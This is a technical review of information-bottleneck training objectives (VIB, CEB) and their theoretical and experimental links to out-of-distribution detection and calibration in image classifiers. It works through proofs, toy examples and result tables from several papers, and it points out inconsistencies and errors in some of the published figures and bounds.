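E[−log q(y|z)] + (1/γ) E[ KL(p(z|x)‖r(z|y)) ]

The simplest version, from *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020), adds standard Gaussian noise to the network's last features f(x) and learns one centre μ_y per class. The KL term is then ½‖f(x) − μ_y‖² on average, so training pulls each picture's code towards the centre of its class.

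### When the class-conditional bound is tighter

Fischer and Alemi describe CEB as a tighter approximation to the IB than VIB. Suppose there are two equally common classes and a one-dimensional code. The encoder maps every input of class A to a Gaussian with mean 3 and every input of class B to one with mean −3, both with standard deviation 1. This code holds about log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information about the input, all of it label-relevant. With a standard Gaussian reference, VIB's penalty is ½ × 3² = 4.5 nats per input, about 3.8 nats more than the code holds. Moving the two means towards zero would reduce the penalty but make the classes overlap. CEB can learn a separate reference for each class, with means 3 and −3. Its penalty is then zero, which is exactly the amount of label-irrelevant information.

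However, VIB can learn its reference too. An equal mixture of the same two Gaussians lowers its penalty to 0.69 nats, which is also exact. *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional* (Geiger and Fischer, 2020) showed that neither bound is tighter in general. An imperfect decoder loosens the VIB bound more, since its error has weight 1 + γ in VIB and γ in CEB. Imperfect references can loosen the CEB bound more, because matching the codes of each class separately is at least as hard as matching their mixture. If the decoder and the references are flexible enough, both bounds become exact.

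Geiger and Fischer conclude that a tighter bound is not the reason CEB has done better than VIB in experiments. They suggest that the CEB loss may give codes useful properties that are not part of the IB objective. This weakens the link between the theory and the results, because a CEB model may succeed for reasons other than the amount of information it retains.

### The rate as a density score

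The CEB penalty requires the true label, so it cannot score an unlabelled test input. To detect OOD inputs, Fischer trained an additional reference r(z) alongside each CEB model, without letting it influence the model, and used it to compute the rate.

The rate of an input x can be written as

R(x) = E[−log r(z)] − H(Z|X = x)

where the average is over the codes the encoder may draw for x. The first term is large when those codes fall where the reference has little density. The second subtracts the spread of the encoder's own distribution. If the spread is the same for all inputs, ranking inputs by rate is the same as ranking them by their average log density under the reference.

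Alemi and colleagues, who proposed the rate as an OOD score in 2018, describe the learned reference as a density model of the data in code space. Their main network had a three-dimensional code and used a mixture of 200 Gaussians as its reference. A code this small is much easier to model than an image. Density models of raw images can also give a higher likelihood to an entirely different dataset than to the one they were trained on, as Fischer points out.

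The two-class example shows how much the rate depends on the reference. All codes below have a standard deviation of 1, and the rates are in nats.

| Input | Code mean | Rate with standard Gaussian | Rate with learned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, class A | 3 | 4.5 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar, activates no learned feature | 0 | 0 | 2.69 |
| Unfamiliar, activates class A's features very strongly | 8 | 32 | 13.19 |
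| Unfamiliar, encoded like class A | 3 | 4.5 | 0.69 |

The learned mixture has little density between the two classes, so the input that activates nothing no longer gets the lowest rate. Neither reference can distinguish the last input from a familiar one, because the two inputs have the same code.

The rate also carries information that predictive entropy lacks. When Alemi and colleagues tested a network on pictures of clothing, it classified a handbag with an unusually long handle with high confidence but gave it a high rate. It gave other pictures a low rate but split its prediction between two classes. But a high rate does not prove that an input is OOD. When Alemi and colleagues mixed ordinary pictures with vertically flipped ones, only five of the ten with the highest rates were flipped. The other five included two pictures that each showed two pairs of trousers.

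### What the objective leaves open

Training makes the rate low on familiar inputs, but this does not guarantee a high rate on unfamiliar ones. *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021) states that a properly trained encoder will return high KL values for OOD images. Its claim concerns the variational autoencoder, a relative of VIB that reconstructs its input instead of predicting a label.

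But the loss constrains the rate only on training data. Two encoders that differ only on pictures of lorries, which are absent from the training set, have the same loss even if the rate on lorries is 50 nats for one and 2 for the other. Only the architecture or the way training proceeds can favour one encoder over the other.

A low average rate on ID inputs limits false alarms but not missed OOD inputs. The rate is never negative, so if it averages 2.3 nats over ID inputs, at most 5% of them can have a rate above 46 nats. If encoders placed codes at random, OOD inputs would probably have high rates, because a density must total one and a reference concentrated on familiar codes leaves little for the rest of code space. But training teaches encoders to send pictures to the regions of the known classes, and they may do the same with unfamiliar pictures.

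Reaching the MNI point does not solve the problem either. Suppose the code is one of ten class names, the classes are balanced, and the encoder names every training picture correctly. This code is at the MNI point. With a uniform reference over the names, the rate of an input x is log 10 − H(Z|X = x), which is 2.30 nats when the encoder puts all its probability on one name and less when it spreads probability over several. A lorry that the encoder confidently names a cat therefore has the same rate as a cat, and no input can have a higher rate. A useful rate requires a property that the MNI criterion does not guarantee, such as a continuous code space with empty regions where unfamiliar inputs can be encoded.

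Fischer acknowledges that the MNI criterion "does not directly apply" to detection, which depends on specific modelling choices. Fischer's measurements suggested that keeping less information than the minimum harms detection, but that keeping more may not. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that excess information causes poor detection.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls the overlap in the last row of the table "feature collapse". *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes the collapse to the loss of important input information during training, the opposite of Fischer's diagnosis.

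### VIB as half of Bayesian inference

A separate argument for VIB concerns confidence directly. An ordinary network has one set of weights, whereas Bayesian inference keeps a probability distribution over many possible sets and averages their predictions. This guards against overfitting but takes a lot of computation. Alemi, Morningstar and colleagues argue in *VIB is Half Bayes* (2020) that VIB provides part of this benefit with much less computation, because it needs a distribution only over codes.

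Their starting point is that a training set is limited in two ways. It contains finitely many inputs, and it usually has only one label for each. They first bound the error from the second limitation. With high probability, the average loss over all the labels an input could have received is at most

loss on the observed label + β KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)) + a constant

This bound still has to be averaged over all possible inputs, which nobody can do. VIB averages over the training inputs instead, which gives its usual loss. Nothing corrects for this substitution, so the loss no longer bounds the true error. VIB therefore protects against having too few labels per input, but not against having too few inputs.

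Alemi and colleagues illustrated the difference by fitting a curve to ten noisy points, with inputs between −5 and 5. They measured how far each method's predicted distribution was from the true one, in bits, both at the ten training inputs and over the whole range:

| Method | At the ten inputs | Over the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1,090 | 3,850 |
| Ordinary network, many labels per input | 0.0004 | 0.10 |
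| Bayesian network | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| VIB, weakest compression shown | 1.85 | 1,130 |
| VIB, medium compression | 0.76 | 1.08 |
| VIB, strongest compression shown | 1.22 | 1.38 |

At its best setting, VIB came fairly close to the Bayesian network. With weaker compression, it did well at the ten inputs and very badly elsewhere, and Alemi and colleagues warn that the model can make arbitrary errors away from the observed data. The training inputs came from the range tested here, so all of it is still in-distribution. OOD inputs are even further from the training data, and the argument does not rule out such errors on them.

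The half-Bayesian reading predicts more moderate confidence on familiar inputs whose label is uncertain, but makes no prediction about unfamiliar inputs. A small demonstration on MNIST is consistent with the prediction for familiar inputs. Among ten images that either an ordinary network or a VIB network had misclassified, the ordinary network's confidence was above 95% on seven. In those cases the VIB network often moved some probability to other classes, typically including the correct one.

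The half-Bayesian derivation also conflicts with the use of the rate. It treats the decoder and the reference as fixed, because both appear in the constant that training ignores. But most VIB models learn both from the same data as the encoder, and the rate was useful in the two-class example because the reference was learned. A model can satisfy both arguments only if its reference is suitable from the start or comes from separate data.

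Alemi and colleagues add a distribution over the encoder's weights, with its own KL penalty, to protect against the shortage of inputs as well. They suggest that this could be as simple as weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. *Fully Bayesian VIB-DeepSSM* (2023) uses this extension on the grounds that it captures uncertainty about the model as well as noise in the data. Confidence on an unfamiliar input then depends on how much predictions differ across plausible sets of weights. In ReLU networks, that difference can stop growing as inputs get farther from the training data, as Ulmer and Cinà proved for ensembles.

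## Proofs that label-only training discards what detection needs

Fischer blamed poor detection on networks that keep too much information. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology start from the same objective but blame networks that keep too little. They argue that a representation containing only what the training target requires cannot contain the other features that would identify an input as unfamiliar.

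### Label blindness

Yang, Yu and Desell study detectors built without class labels. Many of these use self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a surrogate task whose answers come from the images themselves, such as predicting how far each one has been rotated. The detectors then use the network's features to compare new images with familiar ones.

Suppose that an input X has two independent parts, X₁ and X₂. The answer S to the surrogate task depends only on X₁, and the class label Y depends only on X₂. In photographs of faces, X₁ might be the features that tell people apart and X₂ the expression. The label blindness theorem covers any code Z that is sufficient for S and, among such codes, minimises the bottleneck loss. It concludes that

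I(X₂;Z) = 0

so the code holds no information about the expression.

A short proof needs only the chain rule. Every sufficient code has the same prediction term, I(S;Z) = H(S), so the best one is the one with the smallest I(X;Z). That quantity splits into

I(X;Z) = I(X;Z|S) + H(S)

The code Z = S brings the first term down to zero, so every minimal code must do the same. Then

I(X₂;Z) ≤ I(X₂;S) + I(X₂;Z|S) ≤ 0 + I(X;Z|S) = 0

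where I(X₂;S) vanishes because S depends only on X₁.

Yang, Yu and Desell give a longer proof. They assume that the input fully determines the code, which makes I(X;Z) equal to H(Z), and compare codes by their entropy. A code that depends only on X₂ cannot predict S, and one that depends on both parts has more entropy than necessary. The short proof doesn't need that assumption, so it also covers random encoders like VIB's.

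Training a detector only on the known classes selects the training data by X₂. Because X₁ and X₂ are independent, this selection doesn't change the distribution of X₁. Yang, Yu and Desell conclude that I(X₂;Z) and I(Y;Z) are still 0 for the code Z, whichever classes are selected. If this holds over known and held-out classes together, the two groups have the same distribution of codes, and any detector that receives only the code has an AUROC of exactly 50%.

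Federici and colleagues had already proved a weaker result, the no free generalisation theorem. If one code holds less information about the input than another, the richer code can predict some label that the poorer one cannot. The label blindness theorem identifies labels for which this must happen.

The theorem guarantees failure only when the held-out classes differ from the known ones in X₂ alone. A picture of an aeroplane differs from a face in many other ways, so a face detector could still reject it. Yang, Yu and Desell prove separately that a random, finite training set always carries some risk of missing a class. With seven equally common expressions and 30 random training pictures, the next picture shows an expression missing from training about 1% of the time. With 100 training pictures, the chance falls to about one in five million. But real datasets are seldom random samples,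 and a collection of disease images made today cannot include a disease that first appears next year.

The proof holds regardless of where S comes from. If S is the class label, a minimal code discards everything independent of the class.

### Domain feature collapse

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, apply this reasoning to ordinary training with labels. They consider training sets with a single domain, meaning that all the pictures share one setting, such as chest X-rays or satellite images. The input consists of class features X_y and domain features X_d, which are independent of each other, and the domain label has the same value for every training picture. The theorem concludes that a minimal sufficient code for the class has

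I(X_d;Z) = 0

The proof is the one above, with the class label as S, X_y as X₁ and X_d as X₂. For example, the fact that a picture is an X-ray does not help a network distinguish one disease from another. A minimal code therefore leaves out this fact, although a detector could use it to reject a photograph of a dog.

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain classes from many domains, so features that identify the domain also help to identify the class. The theorem therefore predicts problems mainly for specialised classifiers, and Yang and colleagues suggest this is why the usual benchmarks had not revealed them. They also make the stronger claim that the optimisation itself guarantees the loss of domain features, whatever the architecture or training settings.

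### Partial loss and Fano's inequality

Both theorems assume complete compression, which real networks may not reach. To cover partial loss, both papers use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess a variable from a code that holds little information about it. For a variable D with K possible values, guessed from Z with error rate e, it reads

H_b(e) + e log₂(K − 1) ≥ H(D) − I(D;Z)

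where H_b(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e.

Let D record whether an input is ID or OOD, in an equal mix of the two. Then K = 2 and H(D) = 1 bit, which leaves H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I(D;Z). The lowest error rates that this allows are:

| Information about D in the code | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 50% |
| 0.1 bits | 31.6% |
| 0.5 bits | 11.0% |
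| 0.9 bits | 1.3% |

A code that retains a tenth of a bit therefore cannot support a reliable detector.

The inequality limits detection error only if D is the ID-or-OOD variable. Yang, Yu and Desell state it for the true class label, but a detector does not have to name the class. Suppose there are eight equally common classes, four of them known, and the code records only whether the class is known. The best guess at the class is then wrong 75% of the time, while the detector makes no errors.

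The inequality also gives only a lower bound on the information the code holds about D. If a detector has a 5% error rate, the code holds at least 0.71 bits. If the error rate is 40%, the bound falls to 0.03 bits, but the code may still hold the full bit in a form the detector does not use. *Domain Feature Collapse* acknowledges this limit and adds that its experiments do not measure I(X_d;Z) or show that it is zero. In its results for a classifier of colon tissue, softmax confidence had an FPR@95 of 53.0% on pictures from other domains, against 13.2% for a nearest-neighbour score on the same network's features. The features therefore contained information that softmax confidence did not use.

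Finally, I(D;Z) has to be computed over a mix of ID and OOD inputs. D is constant on the training data, so H(D) and I(D;Z) are both zero for every encoder, and the inequality gives no limit.

### One class bit and one domain bit

The domain theorem has the same problem, as a small example shows. Each input consists of a class bit and a domain bit. In training, the class bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the domain bit is always 0, and the label is the class bit. One encoder copies both bits and another ignores the domain bit. After training, inputs come from a new domain where the domain bit is 1.

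| | Copies both bits | Ignores the domain bit |
|---|---|---|
| Codes in training | (0,0) and (1,0) | 0 and 1 |
| I(X;Z) in training | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| I(Y;Z) in training | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| I(domain bit;Z) in training | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Codes in the new domain | (0,1) and (1,1) | 0 and 1 |
| I(domain bit;Z) in an equal mix of domains | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Best possible AUROC | 100% | 50% |

Both encoders are sufficient and minimal, and they have the same bottleneck loss at every compression strength. Both also satisfy the theorem's conclusion, because a bit that never varies has zero mutual information with any code. Yet one encoder supports a perfect detector while the other supports none. The appendix to *Domain Feature Collapse* excludes variables with zero entropy, which include any domain label that stays constant throughout training.

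The theorem does rule something out when domain features vary within the training set. Suppose some X-rays are light and others dark, independently of the disease. Recording the brightness would take up to one extra bit, so a minimal encoder must encode light and dark X-rays of the same disease alike. But it can encode a photograph of a dog differently from both. An encoder that ignores brightness in X-rays but gives all other images a separate code has the same training loss as one that also merges those images with the X-rays.

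The extension of label blindness to selected classes has the same gap. The bottleneck loss covers only the classes in the training set, so it cannot force I(X₂;Z) to be zero over a population that includes other classes. Detection could still plausibly fail if a held-out expression combines familiar mouth and eyebrow movements that the code already ignores. But extending the result from known classes to held-out ones requires an assumption about how the encoder generalises, which neither the exact objective nor VIB's trainable version guarantees.

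### What decides between the two encoders

Since the objective gives both encoders the same score, the outcome depends on the network's initialization, its architecture and whatever else affects training. For example, if a unit multiplies the domain bit by a weight w, the gradient for w contains that bit as a factor. The bit is 0 throughout training, so w keeps its random starting value, and the unit will respond when the bit changes to 1.

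Weight decay removes this response. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, a weight that receives no other gradient falls to 61% of its starting value after 10,000 steps and to 0.7% after 100,000. The response also depends on how the domain is encoded. If the familiar domain has the value 1 instead of 0, the weight acts as an additional constant during training and does receive a gradient.

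Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, analyse the effect of weight decay in a linear model. An input is x = y·a + s, where y is +1 or −1, a is the direction that separates the classes and s is variation unrelated to the label. The network computes z = Ax and classifies z with a linear layer, and training penalises the squared size of all weights. Rows of A that point away from a increase the penalty without improving the prediction, so the best A responds only along a. A shift δ at right angles to a then has no effect on the features, because Aδ = 0. Unlike the information argument, this explanation applies to unfamiliar shifts as well as familiar variation. However, it requires the irrelevant variation along a to be uncorrelated with variation in other directions, because otherwise the classifier can use those directions to cancel it and should keep them.

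Augmentation, architecture and pretraining also affect whether a deep network responds to domain features. Random colour changes during training teach a network to ignore colour, which might have identified a new domain. However, a convolutional network uses the same filters for class and domain features, so an unfamiliar texture can alter the code even though training did not reward detecting it. A network pretrained on varied pictures starts with domain features, but Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single domain gradually narrowed its range of features.

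### The class-subspace bounds

*Beyond the Class Subspace* therefore describes the loss of information geometrically. If a network maps every picture of a class to nearly the same feature vector, C classes produce roughly C points, which span at most C − 1 directions around their average. Yang and colleagues define the class subspace as the few directions in which training features vary most. Let P project a feature vector z onto this subspace, and let P⊥ give the remainder.

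The bounds require that features have little length outside the subspace, for ID and OOD inputs alike:

E‖P⊥z‖² ≤ τ²

They also require OOD features to lie close to ID features inside the subspace, with an average discrepancy of at most ε. The bounds are therefore useful only when both τ and ε are small, and ε depends on the OOD inputs as well as the network.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a feature vector to its k-th nearest training vector. To compare the scores of ID and OOD inputs, Yang and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance W₁, the smallest average amount by which one would have to move one set of scores to turn it into the other. Their theorem states that

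W₁(nearest-neighbour scores) ≤ ε + 4τ²

A similar bound covers scores computed from the logits. These include softmax confidence and the energy score, −log Σ exp(a_k), which depends on the absolute size of the logits. Let W be the weight matrix of the last layer, ‖W‖ the most by which it can lengthen a vector, and η the same quantity for directions outside the class subspace. Then

W₁(energy scores) ≤ ‖W‖ε + ητ

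and for softmax confidence the last term is at most 2ητ. If the last layer nearly ignores the directions outside the subspace, η is small and whatever signal they contain hardly reaches the logits.

The nearest-neighbour bound is too strong as stated. Let all training and ID test features lie at (1, 0) or (−1, 0), with many training points at each, and let the OOD features lie at (1, 0.1) or (−1, 0.1). The class subspace is the horizontal axis, so ε = 0 and τ = 0.1, and the bound allows a difference of at most 0.04. But every ID input has a score of 0 and every OOD input a score of 0.1, so the difference is actually 0.1. The τ² comes from a lemma about squared distances, but the score is an ordinary distance. Moving a feature vector by some amount changes its nearest-neighbour score by no more than that amount, which gives a corrected bound of ε + 2τ. The first step of the published proof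 also has terms of order τ.

Even the corrected bound does not imply poor detection. In this example the scores differ by only 0.1, but all OOD scores exceed all ID scores, so the AUROC is 100%. A small difference makes detection hard only if ID scores vary by much more than that, and the bounds do not include this variation.

The same caution applies to the Mahalanobis distance, which magnifies directions in which the training features vary little. Implementations add a small constant λ to each variance to avoid dividing by zero. Yang and colleagues argue that the contribution from outside the class subspace is then at most of order τ²/λ. If τ² = 0.01, this ratio is 0.01 for λ = 1 but 100 for λ = 0.0001, so the argument requires λ to be much larger than τ².

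Their measurements support the description of the features better than they support the requirement on OOD inputs. They trained a network with 2,048 features on eight single-domain datasets and computed the effective rank, roughly the number of directions with substantial variance. On six datasets, it was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. For example, it was 5.2 on tissue images with six training classes. On photographs of rocks, which vary greatly within each class, the effective rank was 308 for five classes.

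However, the part of the feature vector outside the class subspace was longer on average for OOD inputs than for ID inputs in 28 of 30 ordinary training runs on the six strongly collapsed datasets, and in all ten runs on the other two. The suppressed directions therefore still contained a signal, which a suitable score might magnify or a different training method might strengthen. The group's teacher-guided training is meant to strengthen it.

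### Whether ordinary networks compress at all

Ordinary classifiers train on the prediction loss alone, with no penalty for keeping information. The result by Kolchinsky and colleagues implies that when the input determines the label, even a slight penalty makes the minimal sufficient code the best one. Without a penalty, a full copy of the input is just as good. If ordinary networks do discard irrelevant information, the cause must lie in how they train.

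As evidence that they do, Yang, Yu and Desell cite *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017). Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 randomly initialised networks and plotted each layer's estimated information about the input against its information about the label. They described a fitting phase, in which information about the label rose, followed by a compression phase, in which information about the input fell. When 85% of the input patterns were available for training, the layers' information about the label mostly increased during compression, but with 5% it fell considerably, so compression also removed information relevant to the label.

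Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, disputed that this picture holds generally. The original networks used tanh, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. With ReLU units, they found no compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had attributed compression to the randomness of training on small batches, but Saxe and colleagues reproduced compression using the whole training set in every step, which removes that randomness.

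Another of their findings is more favourable to the label-blindness argument. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers compressed that part during fitting, not in a later phase, even though the layers' total information about the input could keep rising. A network without a separate compression phase may therefore still discard irrelevant features.

A more basic problem is that the quantity on the horizontal axis is uninformative for many networks without random units. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains why. A layer with tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU units can preserve differences between inputs in arbitrarily small variations in its activations. If the inputs are continuous, the mutual information is then infinite. If they are n equally likely training pictures, it is log n whatever the weights are, which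 for 50,000 pictures is 15.6 bits before and after training.

The published curves show changes because the researchers grouped activations into bins before estimating the information. If a bin runs from 0.9 to 1.0, activations of 0.91 and 0.94 count as the same value, although a later layer can still distinguish them. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) points out that such estimates do not correspond to the true values, which are infinite. A falling estimate may mean only that the activations have moved closer together.

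Later studies did not settle the question. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) argues that compression occurs, using estimators that adapt to the activations, and stresses the need for consistent estimation. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several studies that found compression in ReLU networks, including convolutional networks trained on MNIST. But *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found that an MNIST classifier had no clear large-scale compression phase after fitting. It suggests that training may include several fitting and compression phases, and the first compression phase it observed coincided with the rapid fall in training loss.

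*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed the literature and found both supporting and conflicting evidence. It concluded that the visible compression is often geometric, with activations forming tighter clusters, and not necessarily a loss of information. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) similarly states that compression depends strongly on the activation function and the estimator, and that networks can generalise without it.

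Tight clustering and lost information affect detection differently. In the example with OOD features at a height of 0.1, the features are tightly clustered, but a detector can still separate OOD from in-distribution inputs perfectly. VIB adds noise to the code, which makes the mutual information finite and can hide such small differences. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 on the vertical coordinate, ranking inputs by that coordinate gives an AUROC of only 52.8%. A detector that uses the encoder's mean instead of a randomly drawn code would still reach 100%.

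## Controlled experiments that vary the strength of compression

The proofs don't determine which encoder a network will learn, so researchers have to measure how compression affects detection. The cleanest way is to train the same network several times, changing only the compression strength, and compare the resulting confidence, calibration and OOD scores. Three studies come close to this design, all using small greyscale images. Those from 2018 and 2020 are now mainly of historical interest because their networks were small and their tests easy by current standards, but much of the argument that bottlenecks improve detection still depends on them.

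### Rate against entropy on pictures of clothing

In 2018, Alemi and colleagues compared a VIB network with an ordinary one on FashionMNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 images of clothes and shoes in ten classes. Both networks extracted features with the same small convolutional design. The VIB network then compressed the features into a three-dimensional code, while the ordinary network classified all 128 features directly. VIB's classifier also mixed five softmax outputs rather than the ordinary network's one. Differences in the results may therefore come from the code size or the classifier as well as the compression penalty. Accuracy was almost equal, at 92.8% for VIB and 92.9% for the ordinary network.

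Alemi and colleagues then mixed the test pictures with noise, with MNIST digits, or with copies of the test pictures flipped horizontally or vertically. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

| OOD inputs | Ordinary network, entropy | Ordinary network at T = 100, entropy | VIB, entropy | VIB, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 87.3 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.6 |
| MNIST digits | 73.2 | 88.9 | 83.2 | 92.7 |
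| Horizontal flips | 66.0 | 67.8 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| Vertical flips | 85.6 | 92.1 | 86.4 | 89.7 |

With entropy as the score, the bottleneck added 10 points on digits and 3.5 on noise, but made almost no difference on flipped pictures. Switching from entropy to the rate added another 3 to 9.5 points. The rate outperformed the ordinary network's entropy on all four sets.

However, with a higher softmax temperature, the ordinary network detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as VIB. At T = 100, its entropy was a better detector than VIB's rate on noise and vertical flips, and a worse one on digits and horizontal flips. The result for vertical flips depends on the metric, since the rate had the lower FPR@95 (34.4%, against 38.5% for the entropy). Alemi and colleagues report that a higher temperature also improved detection with the VIB network's entropy, but give no numbers.

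A short calculation shows what such a high temperature does. If T is much larger than the logits, all K probabilities are close to 1/K, and the entropy in nats is approximately

H ≈ ln K − Σ_k (a_k − ā)² / (2KT²)

where ā is the average logit. Ranking inputs by entropy then amounts to ranking them by how widely their logits spread. At T = 1, by contrast, the entropy of a confident prediction depends mostly on the gap between the top class and its closest rivals. The scaled entropy therefore uses information about the other logits that the unscaled one nearly ignores.

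Neither of the better OOD scores was good at finding ordinary mistakes. When Alemi and colleagues used the scores to separate wrong from right answers on the unmodified test pictures, the ordinary network's AUROC fell from 91.3% to 74.7% at a temperature of T = 100. The VIB network's AUROC was 91.2% with entropy and 84.7% with the rate. With ten classes, a temperature of 100 also pushes all confidences towards 10%, so it is useful for ranking inputs but not for calibration.

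Horizontal flips are hard to detect because most mirrored clothes, such as T-shirts, still look normal. Shoes are an exception because those in FashionMNIST all point left. Alemi and colleagues found that the rate rose markedly for the three shoe classes, but for most other classes the rates of flipped and normal pictures overlapped heavily. A detector that ranked every mirrored shoe above all normal pictures, and ranked the other seven classes at random, would score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 50% = 65%. The rate scores close to that, at 68.7%, so the low figure mainly reflects how few of the flipped pictures look unusual.

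The study assessed calibration by plotting accuracy against confidence in 20 bins. The VIB network was closer to the diagonal than the ordinary network, which was overconfident. The study did not report an expected calibration error (ECE) that could be compared with later work.

### Sixty networks at seven strengths

In 2020, Fischer ran a stricter comparison, also on FashionMNIST. All 60 networks had the same encoder, the same four-dimensional layer before the classifier and the same training settings. Four were ordinary networks, 28 were VIB networks and 28 were CEB networks, which use a separate reference distribution for each class. Fischer trained four VIB and four CEB networks at each of seven compression strengths, from β ≈ 0.73 down to β ≈ 0.007.

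At β = 0.5, the estimated information about the input settled at 2.3 nats for both VIB and CEB, the same value as at the MNI point. Accuracy fell sharply at β ≈ 0.73.

Fischer reported detection for only two of the seven VIB strengths and one CEB strength. The OOD sets were noise, digits, vertical flips and adversarial examples made with a method called the Carlini–Wagner attack. These are the AUROCs in per cent:

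| OOD inputs | Ordinary network, entropy | VIB at β ≈ 0.018, rate | VIB at β = 0.5, rate | CEB at β = 0.5, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 93.5 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 100.0 |
| MNIST digits | 88.4 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 94.4 |
| Vertical flips | 88.6 | 100.0 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Adversarial examples | 90.7 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 99.7 |

With stronger compression, VIB went from detecting noise perfectly to doing little better than chance. CEB detected noise perfectly at the same nominal strength and with nearly the same estimated information about the input, so the amount of information in the code cannot explain the difference.

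Fischer attributed VIB's failure to the loss of label-relevant information, because the strongly compressed VIB networks also classified noticeably worse. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because VIB and CEB also learn different arrangements of codes, which affects the rate. The results cover only two VIB strengths, so they don't show where between β ≈ 0.018 and β = 0.5 detection broke down, or whether it did so gradually.

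Some of the numbers contradict each other. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, every rejected OOD input ranks as more unusual than every accepted ID input. Therefore

AUROC ≥ 0.95 × (1 − FPR@95)

For VIB at β = 0.5, Fischer lists an FPR@95 of 12.3% and an AUROC of 66.7% on digits, but that FPR@95 requires an AUROC of at least 83.3%. On vertical flips, the listed AUROC is 52.7%, but the FPR@95 of 17.3% requires at least 78.6%. CEB's result on vertical flips is also inconsistent, because an FPR@95 of 0.0% requires an AUROC of at least 95%, and the listed value is 90.7%. Treating OOD as the positive class would not resolve these inconsistencies, since the same inequality holds, and neither would averaging over four networks. The VIB result on noise is consistent (FPR@95 was 80.6%), so there is still evidence that VIB fails there, but the figures for digits and flips are unreliable.

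### Better calibration at the strength that broke detection

In the same networks, calibration was a poor guide to detection. Fischer plotted accuracy against confidence after 2,000, 20,000 and 40,000 training steps, and all the plotted networks moved from underconfidence to overconfidence. The VIB and CEB networks at β = 0.5 were still almost perfectly calibrated after 20,000 steps and ended only slightly overconfident. At β ≈ 0.12, they were nearly as overconfident as the ordinary network. For VIB, β = 0.5 therefore gave almost the best calibration but the worst detection by rate, and the network with perfect detection used weaker compression than the overconfident one at β ≈ 0.12.

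The calibration benefit extends to much larger images. Fischer and Alemi trained 86 networks on ImageNet, six ordinary and 80 with CEB, using two depths, two widths and different amounts of data augmentation. To control for accuracy, they paired each ordinary network with the CEB network closest in accuracy. The CEB network had a lower average ECE in all six pairs, both on normal photographs and on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five intensities. The corrupted photographs still show the known classes, so this tests calibration on shifted inputs rather than detection of unknown classes.

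How much compression a network can tolerate depends on its size. Fischer and Alemi trained 25 CEB networks of one size on CIFAR-10, and the eight with the strongest compression, from β ≈ 0.73 to β ≈ 0.32, fell to chance accuracy. Fischer trained a much larger network on the same data and reached 97.5% accuracy at β = 0.5, which is within that range, compared with 97.1% at β ≈ 0.007.

*Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck* (2024) chooses the compression strength β after training, which avoids retraining for every value. Its average ECE over five datasets was lower than that of VIB, three other bottleneck methods and the calibration methods tested. However, any β with validation accuracy above 50% was a candidate, so good calibration could come with a considerable loss of accuracy.

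### Held-out digits and noise

In *VNDUQE*, Gondkar, Radha and Deng (2026) aim to inspect engineering designs, where an unfamiliar defect should trigger an expensive simulation, but they ran their experiments on MNIST. They trained on nine digits and held out the 8 as an adjacent-OOD class (they call it near OOD). The far-OOD inputs were uniform noise, Gaussian noise and FashionMNIST.

The encoder was a fully connected ReLU network that mapped the 784 pixels through two layers of 1,024 units to a 256-dimensional Gaussian code. The reference distribution was a fixed standard Gaussian, and the decoder was a single linear layer. One network had no compression penalty (β = 0) and the other had β = 0.001. Both networks trained for 50 epochs and sampled their codes at random, so they differed only in the penalty. Both classified about 98.4% of the known digits correctly.

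AUROCs in per cent, with softmax confidence as the score in the first two columns of numbers:

| OOD inputs | Confidence, β = 0 | Confidence, β = 0.001 | Entropy, β = 0.001 | Rate, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out digit 8 | 89.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 68.8 |
| FashionMNIST | 74.2 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 80.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 87.8 | 56.7 | 56.1 | 100.0 |
| Uniform noise | 88.4 | 50.7 | 51.3 | 100.0 |
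| Average | 85.0 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 87.4 |

Compression made softmax confidence better at detecting the unknown digit and clothing. But its detection of uniform noise fell from fairly good to chance, and its average over the four sets fell by almost 13 points. The rate detected noise perfectly but was the weakest of the compressed network's scores on the unknown digit.

### Why entropy and rate fail on different inputs

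The average scores help to explain this pattern. Rates and entropies are in nats:

| Inputs | Rate, β = 0 | Entropy, β = 0 | Rate, β = 0.001 | Entropy, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known digits | 3,061 | 0.01 | 15.95 | 0.03 |
| Held-out digit 8 | 2,139 | 0.15 | 13.39 | 0.54 |
| Gaussian noise | 3,379 | 0.13 | 4,939 | 0.13 |
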